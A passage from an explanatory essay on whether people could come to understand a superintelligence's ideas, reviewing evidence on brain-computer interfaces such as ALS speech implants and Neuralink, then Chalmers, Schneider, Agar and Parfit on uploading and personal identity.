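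He also doubts that anybody could download knowledge from one brain to another, because, as *SRG 4* summarises it, each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format. Two students who both understand gravity have probably stored it in different patterns of connections, so one could not use a file copied from the other. A superintelligence would have to translate its physics separately for every brain. Deutsch should accept this, because he holds that people can learn an idea only by recreating it for themselves. An implant holding a terabyte of the alien's lessons would therefore give someone access to them, but not an understanding of them.

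### What implants could do by late 2026

Brain–computer interfaces record brain signals and turn them into computer commands. The best evidence on them comes from one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. It turned his attempts to speak into text and let him control a cursor. He produced almost two million words, rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, and kept a full-time job.

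His device was a little slower than some earlier ones but far more accurate. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, gives the figures for the earlier devices.

| Speech device | Words a minute | Share of words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier device, vocabulary of 50 words | 62 | 9.1% |
| The same device, vocabulary of 125,000 words | 62 | 23.8% |
| Device that also gave the user a voice and an animated face | 78 | 25% |
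| The man with ALS | 56 on average at home | Under 1% in formal tests |

Most people talk at about 150 words a minute. Brain implants can be durable. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used one at home for around seven years without major technical failures.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk helped to found in 2016, attracts more attention than any of these studies. In *The Merge*, a LIFE cover story about the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, Vance reports that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. The implant let Arbaugh move a cursor with his mind. The company counted 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by November. That month it announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study of the kind companies use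 to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that regulators have not approved the implant itself.

Neuralink's performance figures come from the company, not from published trials. The company says an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits a second on average, that several participants have reached this range, and that one passed 10 bits a second in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company is using its many recordings to make cursor control smoother.

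Those figures, if correct, suggest that the connection is no longer the main obstacle. The best users already send information about as fast as someone using a mouse, and at about the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour generally. A faster connection cannot carry more information than the person produces. Better implants could therefore transform the lives of people who cannot move or speak without improving a healthy person's thinking.

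In the autumn of 2026 Neuralink connected one participant's implant to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) reports that the company has not yet published detailed data on the connection's speed or reliability. The connection does little to merge the participant with the AI. A person who can speak could give Grok the same orders aloud, Grok does its reasoning on its own computers, and the user still has to read or hear the result.

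Speech implants read signals from the brain but send none back. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on human enhancement, told IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that reading signals out seems much easier than writing them in. Cochlear implants do write sound in, and a few experiments have gone further. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to form memories, in patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes there. The stimulation imitated patterns that each patient's brain had produced when remembering successfully, and it improved scores on a memory test by about 35 per cent. This was a real gain in a mental ability, but in a few people with a brain disorder and on a simple task. None of these devices improves a person's ability to reason or lets anyone hold more variables in mind at once, which is the limit that even experts reached with Halford's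 bar charts.

### Chalmers on joining the machines

In 2010, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers described four possibilities for people in a world with superintelligent machines. They could go extinct, live in isolation from the machines, live alongside them as inferiors, or integrate with them and become superintelligent themselves. He compared isolation, perhaps in a virtual world, to a society cutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Living as inferiors might not work if the machines ran enormously faster, and he feared it would make human lives less significant. He preferred integration because it would make people the machines' equals.

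The integration Chalmers describes goes far beyond an implant. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from the 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) concludes, as Amdahl's rule also suggests, that people will probably have to give up their biological brains altogether to match the speed of machines. He calls the move from brain to computer uploading. In one version, technicians freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and build a working model of it. In the gradual version, tiny robots attach themselves to neurons. Each robot learns to imitate its neuron, takes its place and moves on to the next, until no neurons remain.

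Chalmers argues that someone who went through the gradual version would stay conscious. He assumes that each artificial part responds to signals exactly as the original did, so the person goes on acting and talking as before. If consciousness ended along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems extremely unlikely, or fade gradually. If it faded, some people would have lost half their experiences but would sincerely insist that nothing had changed, which he also finds hard to believe. He adds that seeing friends behave normally after partial replacement would convince most people. It probably would, but it shouldn't, because on his assumption the friends would behave normally whether or not they were still conscious.

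A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was scanned. Suppose technicians scan Dave and start the copy while he is still alive. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. Most people would say that Dave is BioDave and that DigiDave is a kind of twin. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

Gradual replacement suggests the opposite, that the person survives. If surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, it seems absurd that any one month's replacement should end his life and begin someone else's, so after 100 months he should still be Dave. Chalmers recognises that this is a slippery-slope argument, and that the same reasoning would imply that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo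 destructive uploading.

### Would the same person understand?

The American philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that a person might not survive merging with a machine. In a 2019 article for the Financial Times, she drew on a Greg Egan story in which surgeons put a small device called the jewel into every newborn's head, where it learns to imitate the brain. By adulthood it does so perfectly, and people have their brains removed and let the jewel take over. Schneider finds it implausible that a person's consciousness would move into the jewel at that moment. She thinks it more likely that the person dies and leaves a very good imitation behind. She and Joseph Corabi have also argued that replacing the brain gradually does not help, because it raises the same doubts about identity.

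The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar treats the decision to upload as a bet. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he grants that an upload might well be conscious. But if it isn't, a person who uploads loses everything, while one who declines misses only some improvements and could probably get others by biological means. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he adds a worry that applies even if machines can be conscious. People whose abilities grow far beyond the human range may stop valuing the experiences and projects of their earlier lives, and so lose their connection with the people they were.

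Agar's second worry is the more important one here. Dave's new parts do what his old ones did, so at the end of the 100 months he understands only what he would have understood anyway. To understand a superintelligence's ideas this way, he would need parts that work differently. Chalmers's argument for survival is strongest when replacement doesn't change how the person thinks, but that kind of replacement doesn't narrow the gap in understanding.

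Suppose that Maria, a physicist, wants to understand a superintelligence's theory of gravity. Each month surgeons replace a little of her brain with something better, which changes 2 per cent of her mental life, including memories, interests and ways of thinking. The changes accumulate as follows.

| Months since she began | Shared with the Maria of the month before | Shared with the Maria who began |
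|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 12 | 98% | 78% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% |
| 100 | 98% | 13% |

In the hundredth month somebody understands the theory, but whether that person is Maria depends on which column matters. Schneider and Agar could point to the last column and say that a near-stranger has the understanding Maria wanted. They could add that if surgeons had made all the changes in one night, nobody would think the result was Maria.

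The British philosopher Derek Parfit would have pointed to the middle column. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he distinguished connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or keeping an intention, from continuity, meaning overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The last Maria has few direct links with the first, but an unbroken chain connects them. Parfit thought that relations like these are what matter in survival, whatever people decide to say about identity. Thomas Reid had described such a chain two centuries earlier. In his example, a general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging.

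Growing up does the same to everyone. Most adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three, and a forty-year-old physicist shares hardly any beliefs or interests with the toddler she once was. The man who recalled in an online discussion how little he could have understood in kindergarten still spoke of that child and the adult who later learned about semiconductors as the same person. If he can remain the same person through a chain of small changes, it is hard to deny that Maria could too. Deutsch's account of people fits this view. He told Harris that people begin to change their inborn desires as soon as they are born. His favourite example was parachuting, in which people turn a natural fear of heights into fun.

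Growing up differs from Maria's treatment in at least two ways. A child keeps most of the neurons she was born with, which matters to anyone who thinks a person survives only as long as her brain does. Children also take part in the changes. A girl stops believing in ghosts because the idea no longer fits with other things she has learned, and a parachutist enjoys the jump because she knows about the parachute. If Maria's new parts simply installed new convictions each month, her old self would have played no part in forming them. If they only let her hold more in mind, and she used the extra room to work through the theory and test it against what she already believed, her case would be much closer to the child's. That kind of enhancement takes time, which a machine a million times as fast as she is might not give her.

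Deutsch's chimpanzee is a case without such a process. If surgeons gave it the program of a human mind and the patient then mastered quantum theory, most people would say that the surgeons had replaced the chimpanzee with a person, not that the chimpanzee had come to understand the theory. They would have to say something similar about a human who received a superintelligence's program in a single operation.
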